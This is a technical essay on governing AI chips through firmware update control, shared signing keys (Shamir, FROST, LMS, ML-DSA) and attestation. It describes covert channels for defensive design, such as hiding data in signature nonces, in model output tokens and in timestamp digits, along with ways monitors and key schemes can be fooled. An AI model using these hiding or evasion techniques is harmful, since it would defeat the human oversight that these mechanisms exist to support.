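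Letting owners refuse updates gives them real protection, even though governments keep plenty of power. A government that wants wider reports from the chips has to approach the owners, who can read the demand, challenge it in court or make it public. If updates are compulsory, the government can have the wider reporting added to a security fix that owners must install.

### Updates that owners cannot ignore

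Enforcing rules cannot rely on voluntary updates, so Petrie and Aarne proposed expiring licences that state a minimum firmware version. An owner can still ignore a fix until the current licence expires, so a three-month licence allows a delay of up to three months. Guaranteeing a fix within days would require licences that last only days. The hypothetical company's 10,000 chips would need about 1.2 million three-day licences a year, compared with 40,000 three-month ones.

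Software could handle most of that work, but some data centres have no internet connection, for security reasons. For these, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. Licences could then enter as often as necessary without opening a path for data to leave.

Another problem with Petrie's firmware design is that an owner could save licences for later. Ten of the sample licences would keep a chip running on a flawed version for almost two months. Petrie suggests that, before issuing new licences, regulators ask for proof that the owner has used its old ones.

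The chip also has to keep a record of which licences it has used. One-way fuses are the safest place for that record, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and a chip had 100 left, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years.

Petrie's alternative does not use the fuses. The chip generates a request containing random data and accepts only a licence issued in response to it, so an owner cannot collect licences in advance. The licensing body then has to answer every request promptly, or chips will stop.

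With short licences, forced updates can deliver a repair or a new rule within days, but also a wider report. O'Gara and colleagues mention that a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. The company could then reject version 8 and keep working slowly while it disputed the change.

As another safeguard, *International Security Applications* suggests letting a licence from any one of several major states keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to license it. An owner who objected to version 8 could look for a state whose licences still accepted version 7. But a state could also let its own companies keep running a version with a known flaw.

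### Rules that can only loosen

Under a ratchet, an update can remove restrictions but cannot add any. Designers can get much the same effect by making updates voluntary, because owners will install only the updates that benefit them. *International Security Applications* notes that owners would then not need to worry about a later update making their chips phone home.

The rules would have to start out strict, since nobody could tighten them later. The paper describes a hypothetical major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. New chips might then block every workload above a moderate size, and later updates would add exceptions for particular types of work. The first of these chips might go only to data centres that run approved models, with research moving onto them gradually. Nobody could lower the size limit if better algorithms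 later made smaller workloads dangerous, or force owners to fix a flaw that let them exceed it.

A company could also make a bad bargain under a ratchet based on voluntary updates. Suppose version 8 doubled the permitted size of a training run but added workload fingerprints to the monthly report. The company might accept the trade, and once the update advanced the rollback counter, the company could not reinstall version 7.

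To prevent this, permanent code could apply a separate ratchet to the report, comparing the old and new lists of reported items and rejecting any update that adds an item. It could not easily detect extra information that the new firmware hid inside an item already on the list.

### A guaranteed minimum

A baseline ruleset reduces what owners lose by refusing an update. Petrie and colleagues describe two forms. In one, a chip allows any computation if it can confirm that it is in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. In the other, authorities sign particular workloads as permanently safe, such as a specific model running with specific safeguards.

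If the baseline allowed clusters of up to 64 chips, the hypothetical company could reject version 8 and divide its 10,000 chips into about 156 separate clusters. It could no longer train a large model across all the chips, but it could still serve many customers. If authorities had signed the most popular models as safe, most of the chips that serve customers might not need an operating licence.

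Designers would have to set the baseline correctly the first time. Petrie and Aarne warn that a generous baseline would weaken the mechanism, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. If an owner found a way to make a large cluster look like 156 small ones, the owner could use it for the life of the chips. Signed workloads carry a similar risk, because people may discover a model's capabilities long after its release.

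A baseline also does not limit reports from chips that run the full ruleset. A company that needs all 10,000 chips to work together would still have to accept version 8.

### Rules about later rules

Dalrymple's idea of a permanent layer of rules governing later rules would block version 8 directly. Besides the problem of defining "phoning home", Petrie and colleagues point out that the language for writing rules would have to be general enough to cover future needs, yet simple enough for people to work out what would count as a back door. They also doubt that the people with the power to set the rules would choose to limit their own power.

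Rice's theorem is also an obstacle, because it shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a particular non-trivial behaviour. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how much the theorem matters for AI workloads. For firmware, designers could get around it by accepting only updates written in a restricted form that a checker can analyse, but the checker would then reject some harmless updates, possibly including an urgent repair.

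Numerical limits are easier to enforce. Permanent code could ensure that a chip reports no more than once a month, regardless of the firmware's instructions. The code would only need to control when a report leaves the chip, without analyzing the firmware.

### Commitments with an end date

Owners could also restrict their own chips through binding commitments. An owner would place its chips under a ruleset for a fixed period and could not remove it early, and other parties could verify this. Petrie and colleagues see this as a middle option between verification and rules imposed from outside. Two rival developers could each agree to limit their training runs if the other did the same. If both promised to renew well before the end date, a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

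Neither developer would want to go first, so they could take turns. If each had 10,000 chips and committed 1,000 at a time, neither would ever be more than 1,000 chips ahead of the other in accepting limits. A developer that saw its rival stop could stop too.

Commitments can add a rule quickly, but only for owners who agree to it. They do little to constrain a custodian, because firmware enforces the commitment and whoever signs the next version could cancel or extend it. An owner could instead commit to installing no new firmware for six months. That would block any update that makes the chip report more information, but also any update that fixes a fault.

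### One key for repairs and another for reports

Version 8 is hard to refuse because it combines a necessary repair with an unwanted report. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different numbers of signatures for different types of update. Designers could go further and use one key to sign repairs and another to sign changes to what the chip reports.

The chip would keep the program that writes and signs its reports separate from the rest of the firmware. Changes to that program would need a scope key, which a slower and more broadly representative group could hold. A repair key would cover everything else, and its custodian, perhaps the chip maker, could act within days. The custodians would have to split version 8 into two files, so that the repair could go out at once while the wider report waited for the second group to sign it.

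Separating the repair key from the scope key works only if an update signed with the repair key cannot replace the public key that the chip uses to check scope signatures. Petrie's licensing design does not meet this condition, because the chip maker could replace the regulator's public key in an update. To keep the two powers separate, the chip would have to store the scope group's public key in hardware or permanent code and prevent the rest of the firmware from overwriting the reporting program.

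Some risk would remain because the reporting program depends on other firmware for its data. If each report included the time of a location ping to the nearest microsecond, a malicious patch to that other firmware could encode the size of the cluster in the last few digits. The report would look normal, and the reporting program would be unchanged. Version 7's report would leave much less room for this because it contains only the fact that the chip is in an allowed country.

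Separate keys also slow down some repairs. A fix to the reporting program has to wait for the scope group, so designers would want to keep that program as small as possible.

### The owner's signature

Phones offer a precedent for requiring an owner's consent to firmware updates. Device makers used to guard their signing keys and limit the number of people with access, but Google (2018) argued that this left those people exposed to coercion and social engineering. On its Pixel 2 phone, a separate security chip guards the keys to the user's data, and nobody can replace the firmware that checks the user's password without entering that password. Someone who stole both a phone and Google's signing key could not install malicious firmware on that chip without the user's cooperation.

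As a further safeguard, if someone replaces the program on the Pixel 2's security chip anyway, the update erases the secrets the chip holds, according to *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (2019), a set of conference slides. To avoid that loss, engineers can install a new program beside the old one, and the secrets move across as the user needs them. The slides cite a principle from the Android 9 specification that holding the firmware signing keys should not be enough to produce firmware that leaks a user's secrets.

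An AI chip could require the owner's signature on every update as well as the custodian's. The owner could then refuse an update even if every government wanted it. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, already supports a second signature of this kind.

Unlike a phone's security chip, which protects the owner from other people, an AI chip that enforces rules must also protect other people from its owner. An owner with a veto over every update could block a repair that closed a loophole. A better arrangement would require the owner's signature only for changes to the reporting program and allow the repair key alone to authorize other repairs.

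Designers could also borrow the idea of erasing secrets, by having the chip accept an urgent update without the owner's signature but wipe the owner's models and data first. The owner would almost certainly notice, and the new firmware could not read the erased material. It could still read whatever the owner loaded next, and a developer in the middle of a training run would lose all progress since the last saved copy.

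A government could still order an owner to sign, but the owner would at least know about the change. Cloud customers would not have this protection. If the hypothetical company rented its chips, the cloud provider would hold the owner's key and might agree to report fingerprints of its customers' workloads.

### A cap on outgoing data

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) mentions the information barrier, an approach from US national laboratories that keeps the detailed measurements inside the equipment and shows inspectors only a simple result, such as pass or fail.

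A fixed circuit on an AI chip could count the bytes in each report and close the channel at a set total. A statement containing a chip identifier, a firmware hash, a yes-or-no answer and a common type of signature takes up less than 120 bytes. A cap of 200 bytes a month would allow one such statement but block almost all of a thousand workload fingerprints. The circuit would need no information about the firmware, and custodians could still repair the firmware or add new rules.

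But even a tight cap leaves some room, which adds up across a large fleet. With 80 bytes to spare, each chip could send two fingerprints, and 10,000 chips could send 20,000. A fixed cap could also hinder legitimate changes. Petrie and Aarne want signatures that resist quantum computers, but the smallest signature in ML-DSA, a US standard for this purpose, is 2,420 bytes. A cap that allowed for it would leave space for about 75 fingerprints if the firmware later went back to shorter signatures.

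Malicious firmware could also get around a cap on the chip by hiding a report in the large amounts of ordinary data the chip sends out, instead of using the official channel.

Moving the limit outside the chip would make it easier to inspect and replace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for separate verification hardware, partly because tightening the security of built-in features could mean delaying or replacing the whole AI chip. If someone found a flaw in an external device, technicians could replace the device and keep the chips.

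In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device of this kind for the edge of a data centre. It hashes all the traffic that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to an inspector. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything on the inspector's line, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else has gone out. The owner also controls a stage that evens out message timing, because a dishonest device could otherwise encode information in the gaps between messages.

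The inspector can later challenge the owner to submit the data behind particular hashes to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the inspector. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, but the design still needs testing.

The gateway protects the owner well on the inspector's line, but ordinary traffic is harder to control. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with strict checks, someone who controlled a model's output could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the short piece of text a language model produces at each step. They were concerned about owners smuggling data past an inspector, but dishonest firmware might use the same method against an owner. A recipient posing as a customer could request 10,000 tokens and receive about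 1,000 hidden bits, enough for three full fingerprints.

### Whether owners know what they are verifying

*International Security Applications* claims that FlexHEG would allow only deliberate verification, not arbitrary surveillance, because users could always know what they were verifying and could always refuse. This is the paper's main reassurance about verification-based agreements, and it holds only if owners can inspect both the firmware and the reports and can decline an update without losing the use of their chips.

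An owner who wants to inspect the firmware needs its source code, because attestation supplies only a hash. The owner also needs a way to confirm that the source code matches the firmware installed on the chip.

To inspect a report, the owner has to read it before anyone encrypts it. For a simple location statement, the chip could give the owner a signed but unencrypted report, and the owner could encrypt it and send it on. This would not work for FlexHEG proposals that involve secret tests of AI models, because an owner who could read the tests could train a model to pass them.

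Even a report that the owner can read may contain hidden information. Many signatures include a random number, and a chip can be made to choose that number so that the signature carries a message. For example, the chip could generate valid signatures until the last byte of one matched the byte to be sent, which would take 256 attempts on average. If 10,000 chips each sent one byte a month this way, they could transmit 312 complete workload fingerprints a month.

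*True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) defends against this in a much simpler device, the small USB token that people use to log in to websites. The token and the user's browser produce each signature together, so the token cannot choose the random number alone. The browser gets either a normal signature or an error, and it never learns the token's secret key. Logging in took the token 57 milliseconds, compared with 23 for the standard method.

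An owner's server could do for an AI chip what the browser does for a login token, and the delay would not matter for a monthly report. But Dauterman and colleagues relied on the token doing only a few simple calculations, which the browser can check. An owner could check a yes-or-no statement about location in much the same way, but a summary of a month's computing on thousands of chips would be much harder to check. Dauterman and colleagues' guarantee also excludes signals sent through timing.

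Owners can refuse if updates are voluntary or if the reporting program needs their signature, but not if a licence requires version 8. The claim is therefore reasonable for a chip that only verifies simple statements and never forces an update, but not for a chip with enforced rules, even though the hardware may be identical. A custodian could turn the first kind of chip into the second by persuading owners to install one update that makes all later ones compulsory.

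No single proposal meets all three requirements in the table. The most promising combination is forced repairs for most of the firmware, the owner's signature for the reporting program, and an external gateway that lets the owner see every report. Regulators would then have to openly get the owner's consent for any new report, through a law or a contract.

| Device | Patch a flaw within days | Add a new rule | Block covert widening of reports |
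|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary updates | Only if the owner installs the patch | Only if the owner agrees | Yes, if the owner can inspect the update |
| Forced updates through licences | Yes, if licences last only days | Yes | No |
| Ratchet | Only if the owner installs the patch | No | Partly; an update may bundle a wider report with a benefit |
| Baseline ruleset | Yes, except in the baseline | Yes, above the baseline | No, but the owner can refuse and keep limited use |
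| Rules about later rules | Yes, except in the permanent layer | Yes, within permanent limits | Only if someone can define the forbidden behaviour |
| Binding commitment | Yes, unless the owner has committed to a fixed version | Only for owners who commit | No, unless the commitment excludes all updates |
| Separate repair and scope keys | Yes, except in the reporting program | Yes, but new reports need the scope key | Partly; a repair can still hide data in existing items |
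| Owner's signature on every update | Only if the owner signs | Only if the owner signs | Yes, if the owner can inspect the update |
| Fixed cap on outgoing data | Yes, except in the cap | Yes, if its reports fit under the cap | Partly; it limits the amount but not the content |

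## Cryptographic evidence on shared signing

Requiring a quorum of states to approve firmware updates offers no protection if a single key holder can make a chip accept one. There are two cryptographic ways to prevent this. In a multi-signature, which FlexHEG uses, each approver signs with its own key and the chip counts the valid signatures. In a threshold signature, the custodians hold shares of one key and produce a single signature together, without anyone assembling the key.

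An AI chip could easily check several independent signatures before accepting a firmware update, since much simpler hardware already can. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents an open-source bootloader, the program that checks and starts a device's firmware, for a general-purpose microcontroller. The bootloader verifies the signatures without special security hardware.

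Anyone with a multi-signed file can see which approvers signed it, but the chip has to store a list of public keys or a hash of the list. If a thief steals one key, every chip needs a new list.

With a threshold signature, the chip stores one public key and performs one ordinary signature check. The custodians can replace their key shares without contacting any chip, but the signature doesn't reveal which of them took part.

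### Splitting a key into shares

A signing key is a number, typically about 77 digits long. The method for splitting it, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

Suppose three custodians want any two of them to be able to sign, and the signing key is the number 7. They need a random line that has height 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. Each custodian gets the remainder when a point's height is divided by 11. Custodian 1 gets 10 because f(1) = 10, custodian 2 gets 2 because f(2) = 13, and custodian 3 gets 5 because f(3) = 16.

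Two points determine a line, so any two custodians could work out its height at zero. Custodians 1 and 3 would multiply their shares by 7 and 5, weights that depend only on which custodians take part. The total is 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. One share reveals nothing about the height at zero, because a line through a single point can have any height there. A 3-of-5 rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

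Rival states would not accept one party drawing the line, because that party would know the key. Instead, each custodian can draw its own secret line and send every other custodian one point on it. If the three lines are 2 + 5x, 4 + x and 1 + 8x, they add up to 7 + 14x, or 7 + 3x modulo 11. Custodian 1 adds the three heights at x = 1, which are 7, 5 and 9, and gets 21. Modulo 11 that is 10, which is its share. The key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but nobody has seen all three of those numbers.

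To reissue the shares, the custodians add a random line that equals 0 at x = 0, such as 4x. The shares become 3, 10 and 6, and custodians 1 and 3 still get 7 × 3 + 5 × 6 = 51, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. A thief who stole custodian 1's old share and later custodian 3's new one would get 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which leaves 1, the wrong key.

Reissuing the shares once a year protects against thieves who collect them over several years, provided the custodians destroy the old shares and all their backups. This works as well as replacing every key once a year, and it doesn't require a new list of keys on every chip. However, the signing key itself never changes, so anyone who assembles it even once can use it for as long as the chips trust it.

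Enough custodians acting together could also abuse this flexibility by reissuing the shares under a weaker rule, or by assembling the key and giving it to one ministry. The chips would still accept signatures made with the key. Approvers in a multi-signature scheme could hand over their private keys too, but the chip would still require three signatures, and the file would still show whose keys made them.

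### Signing together in two rounds

The best-known protocol for shared signing is FROST. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) set it out in an internet specification, RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. FROST produces a Schnorr signature, a common type that suits sharing because signers can add their parts together.

The example needs one more ingredient, the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every 11 steps. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. Anyone can find the 7 behind this 13 by trial and error, but with numbers of realistic size the search should be hopeless. Custodians 1 and 3 sign an update as follows:

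1. **Key generation.** The custodians have shares 10, 2 and 5, and the chip stores the public key, 13.
2. **Commitments.** Each signer picks two fresh random numbers, called nonces, and publishes 2 raised to each of them. Custodian 1 picks 4 and 2, and publishes 16 and 4. Custodian 3 picks 6 and 5, and publishes 18 and 9.
3. **Partial signatures.** Both signers hash the firmware together with all the commitments to get a multiplier for each signer, say 3 and 2. They combine the commitments into R = 16 × 4³ × 18 × 9², which leaves 16 modulo 23. Then they hash R, the public key and the firmware to get a challenge, say 5. Custodian 1 computes 4 + 3 × 2 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 360, which leaves 8 modulo 11. Custodian 3 computes 6 + 2 × 5 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 141, which leaves 9.
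4. **Combination.** The sum is 17, which leaves 6. The signature is the pair (16, 6).

The chip checks that 2^6 equals R × 13^5 modulo 23. Both sides equal 18, so it accepts the signature. This is an ordinary Schnorr check, and nothing in it shows that two custodians were involved.

Each signing session needs fresh nonces. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier draft of the specification, warned that a single malicious participant could otherwise recover the key. A lone signer can safely compute its nonces from the key and the message. If custodians in a group did the same, a malicious one could request several signatures on the same file and change its own commitments each time. An honest custodian would then reuse its nonces with a different challenge. Each partial signature is an equation with three unknowns, the two nonces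 and the custodian's share of the key, so three sessions could reveal the share. Restoring a signing device from a backup that contains old nonces creates the same danger.

A custodian can spoil a signing session by sending a wrong partial signature. Because each share has a matching public value, the others can identify that custodian and start again with someone else. They could also keep the partial signatures as a record of who took part, but outsiders would depend on a participant to provide it.

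### The warnings about elliptic curves

FROST is only as secure as the mathematical group it uses. Four of the five versions in RFC 9591 use elliptic curves of about 256 bits, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519. Those curves came under suspicion in December 2026.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer. He inferred this from a list of algorithms that the NSA had told operators to look for.

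Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a weaker conclusion from the same list. Older NSA guidance already preferred the larger P-384 curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack.

Other evidence favours Valsorda. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, which to cryptographers means that it is weaker than expected. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, pointed out that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 certificates used to sign other certificates, while it still accepts 2,048-bit RSA ones. Nobody has said publicly how much an attack would cost, but the suspicion alone is a good reason not to use P-256 for a key that has to last the life of a chip.

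An attacker who can calculate a private key from its public key doesn't need to steal anything from the custodians. One such calculation is enough to forge a threshold signature. Forging a 3-of-5 multi-signature on a single curve takes three, which adds little protection.

A multi-signature lets approvers use different algorithms, which a threshold signature can't do. If the chip requires three of five signatures and no more than two approvers use the same algorithm, an attacker who breaks one algorithm still needs at least one more signature. FROST, a threshold scheme, could move to a larger curve, because Connolly and colleagues require only a suitable group and a hash function, but a large enough quantum computer would break that curve too.

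### ML-DSA and the lattice results

ML-DSA, the main US standard for signatures that resist quantum computers, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure that keeps the keys small. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this kind of structure.

Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time grows roughly as

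n^(poly(r) × log n),

where n is the size of each structured block, r is the number of blocks, and poly(r) is some polynomial in r. If r stays fixed, this grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and gains strength by raising r, which makes the attack far more expensive. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest version of ML-DSA, and the best earlier attacks, though cheaper, are also far out of reach.

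NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assessed Anthropic's results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve but cannot say whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the work had lowered Anthropic's own "long-term confidence" in two of the standards.

Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using these algorithms to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. That is sensible for software, which its makers can change later, but a chip designer about to fix an algorithm in silicon has to choose before knowing how the research turns out.

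An earlier result shows how quickly confidence in a newer scheme can fall. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that an AI model developed in about 60 hours on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack cut the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, no production system was at risk, and the method does not extend to ML-DSA. But if a chip maker had already burned a key for the smallest version into its products, it could not have fixed them with an update.

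Sharing an ML-DSA key is harder than sharing a Schnorr key. An ML-DSA signer has to discard any attempt whose numbers fall outside a set range, because those numbers could reveal the key. The smallest version takes 4.25 attempts on average. If three custodians each had to pass such a test in the same attempt, they would need about 77 attempts (4.25³). That would be tolerable for firmware released every few months. A more serious problem is that the chip accepts only signatures made of small numbers, while Shamir's method produces large shares.

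Cryptographers have proposed ways around this for small groups, but standardisation is at an early stage. NIST scheduled a third set of preview talks on its call for threshold schemes for September and October 2026. States that wanted to use ML-DSA sooner could use a multi-signature, which needs only the existing standard.

### Hash-based signatures and their counters

The security of hash-based signatures depends on a hash function, which every firmware signature needs anyway, rather than on lattices or elliptic curves. This makes them a conservative choice for a key that nobody can replace. The NSA's guidance for national security systems lists two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware.

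Both are built from one-time keys. Suppose a message has two digits, each from 0 to 15. For each digit, the signer starts with a secret value and hashes it 15 times. The result is part of the public key. To sign the digit 3, the signer reveals the value after three hashes. The chip hashes it 12 more times and compares the result with the public key.

A forger could turn a signed 3 into a 7 by hashing the revealed value forward. To prevent this, the signer also signs a checksum, equal to 30 minus the sum of the two digits, using a longer chain of 30 hashes. Raising a digit lowers the checksum, and the forger would have to run the hash function backwards to sign the lower checksum.

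The protection fails if the signer uses the same key twice. Suppose the signer signs (3, 12) and then (12, 3), which both have a checksum of 15. The forger now has the value for 3 in both digit chains and the value for 15 in the checksum chain. Since (7, 8) also has a checksum of 15, the forger can hash forward from the two digit values to produce a valid signature for it, although nobody approved that message.

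LMS and XMSS combine many one-time keys under one public key. A common size has 1,024 keys, while a chip that received four updates a year for eight years would need only 32. The signer has to keep a counter so that it never uses a key twice. Backups are dangerous because a device restored from an old copy may have an old counter and reuse keys. NIST's 2020 recommendation on these schemes requires signing hardware that never exports the private key, which rules out ordinary backups.

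Splitting custody of one such key adds the further risk that custodians A, B and C might use one-time key number 17 for one file while C, D and E use it for another. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any two groups that can sign share at least one member, here C, who could notice the reuse and refuse to sign. This safeguard fails if C is dishonest or has lost track of the counter. Under a 2-of-5 rule, two groups might share no members, and then nobody would notice the reuse.

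Separate keys are simpler because each approver in a multi-signature keeps its own LMS key and counter. A mistake by one approver then exposes only that approver's signature to forgery. SLH-DSA, another hash-based standard, needs no counter, but its signatures are much larger.

### Whether speed and size matter

Firmware is signed so rarely that the speed of signing hardly matters. FROST requires two messages from each signer, who can send the first before the firmware is ready. Even if each round took a day, reviewing the update would probably take longer than signing it. Operating licences are issued far more often. The hypothetical company's 1.2 million three-day licences a year amount to one every 26 seconds, so any group that shared the licensing key would have to automate its approval.

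The size of the signatures matters little either way.

| Scheme | One signature | Three signatures | Can custodians share one key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 192 bytes | Yes, with FROST |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 bytes | 1,152 bytes | Yes |
| LMS, 1,024 one-time keys | 1,452 bytes | 4,356 bytes | Yes, with a shared counter |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 4,627 bytes | 13,881 bytes | Only with protocols outside the standard |
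| SLH-DSA, smallest signature | 7,856 bytes | 23,568 bytes | Only through slow joint computation |

Three SLH-DSA signatures would add about 0.14% to a 16-megabyte firmware file. The list of approvers' public keys can also be sent with the file, so the chip only has to store a 32-byte hash of the list.

Chips check signatures much more often than custodians make them, because secure boot repeats the check at every start. Most of the work is hashing the firmware, which the chip does once regardless of how many approvers signed. SHA-256 processes a 16-megabyte file in about 262,000 blocks. For the LMS version in the table, checking each signature takes about 4,300 more blocks, so three signatures add roughly 5% to the work of hashing the file. This would not noticeably slow down a server that takes minutes to start.

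Efficiency is therefore a weak argument for threshold signatures on AI chips. Their main advantage is that custodians can reissue shares without changing the chips. They are worth using only if this outweighs losing a visible record and the option to mix algorithms.

### A public key that has to outlast its algorithm

A chip's first public key needs to stay secure from the design stage until the last owner switches the chip off. That period can last most of a decade, whereas HAWK's smallest version lost most of its expected strength in 60 hours.

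Garrett notes that most security chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. If P-256 is weak, the owners can switch to RSA, which signs much more slowly, but they cannot add a post-quantum algorithm.

Crypto agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without interrupting a system, would avoid this. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) includes hardware and firmware in its definition. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to verify firmware. Asking before signing the contract would let buyers find out in time whether the change requires replacing the board.

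However, agility protects a chip only if the custodians retire its old key before an attacker can forge signatures with it. Hurst warns that a device that trusts both an old key and its replacement is still exposed to anyone who can forge signatures with the old one. On an AI chip, the forger could also sign an update that removes the new key. Chips that had been offline or whose owners had declined updates would still trust the old key and remain vulnerable. The mechanism for replacing keys also lets custodians legitimately replace the list of approvers, so it needs at least as much protection as the firmware.

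It is safer to require two unrelated algorithms from the beginning. CIRG encourages such hybrids, along with the highest security level that each application can support. Each approver could sign with both LMS and the largest version of ML-DSA, and the chip would count the approval only if both signatures were valid. Signatures from three approvers would add about 18 kilobytes to an update. Neither an advance in attacks on lattice cryptography nor a mistake with an LMS counter would be enough on its own to forge their approval.

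### What the signers know

Shared signing limits what one thief or one dissenting custodian can do, but it gives the signers no information about what the firmware does. Answering questions about his bootloader, Tolkachev said it protects against the theft of a single key and against one person deciding alone to release firmware. He expected the other signers to review each release.

If they miss something, the damage may be permanent. When asked what would stop approved firmware from overwriting the bootloader and its keys, Tolkachev replied that the hardware on that microcontroller could not prevent it. One malicious release with enough signatures could therefore replace the list of approvers, even if the bootloader had counted the signatures correctly. An AI chip would need a hardware lock that stops ordinary firmware from changing the list.

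In the hypothetical case, the custodians' signing devices would receive only a 32-byte hash, so all five custodians could sign version 8 without learning that it does more than repair a flaw. To find out, they would have to read the source code and confirm that it matches the file, as the chips' owners would.

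## Whether outsiders can detect a changed update

To notice the wider report in version 8, a chip owner or a foreign government would have to know what the new source code does and whether the signed file was built from that code. They would also have to know which file the chips are running and whether the custodian has secretly signed any others. Developers of phones, apps and cloud services have built tools for each of these checks, though rarely for all of them in one product.

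### From source code to signed file

If the custodian publishes its source code, anyone can compare versions 7 and 8 and find every changed line, including the ones that add cluster size and workload fingerprints. This works best for small programs. Linux has millions of lines, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, after decades of public scrutiny. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert consulted for the paper said such a hypervisor would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

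Published code proves little by itself, because the custodian could publish one program and sign another. Outsiders can detect this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code with the same tools and settings gets the same file, byte for byte. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible because compilers insert details such as the date or folder names.

An independent laboratory could check version 8 as follows:

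1. Download the source code and compare it with version 7's.
2. Compile it with the compiler and settings that the custodian used.
3. Remove the signature from the released file, since only the custodian can produce that part, and compare the hashes of the two files.
4. Publish the hash, so that owners only have to compare it with the one their chips report.

The custodian has to record its build conditions for this to work. The ArmoredWitness project, which makes a small open-source device for monitoring public logs, records them for its own firmware. Each entry from transparency.dev gives the exact version of the source code, the compiler, the settings and the hash of the finished file.

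The platform can also prevent reproducible builds. davek writes in *Binaries Under Doormats* that the messaging app Signal offers them only on Android, because Apple makes them impossible for apps. An AI chip maker that kept its compiler secret would create the same obstacle.

Even a perfect match is reliable only if the compiler hasn't been tampered with. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that added a back door to a program and copied the trick into new versions of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. Every laboratory that used such a compiler would produce the same file, back door included, and report a match. To guard against this, states could each rebuild the compiler from its source code, starting from unrelated older compilers, and check that the results are identical.

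### What attestation can confirm

Attestation connects the file to the chip. As each stage of firmware loads, the chip adds its hash to a running measurement, which starts at M_0 = 0:

M_i = hash(M_(i−1), hash(stage i)).

A change to any stage changes the final measurement, which the chip signs. The recipient first confirms that the chip is genuine, then compares the measurement with a reference value, as Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustMee*.

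Apple has made this check automatic in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that attest to running publicly listed software.

But outsiders may have to wait to examine that software. According to a copy of Apple's text on ComputerBase, Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update is available, whichever is sooner. If the custodian of an AI chip took the full 90 days and its firmware expired after three months, a version could run until it had nearly expired before outsiders could inspect it.

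Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any way to widen staff access to a running server, such as loading extra software. AI chips would need a similar rule. If the firmware can load a parameter file that neither the measurement nor the public record covers, the custodian can add a recipient without changing the firmware's hash.

The chip maker normally supplies the reference value, but a rival state may not trust it to do so. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspecting and inspected sides produce the value together by emulating a compliant start-up on hardware that keeps each side's data confidential. The inspected side can include its private code, and the inspectors receive only the resulting measurement. Both sides need an independent reason to trust the hardware that runs the emulation, because a back door in it could falsify the reference value too.

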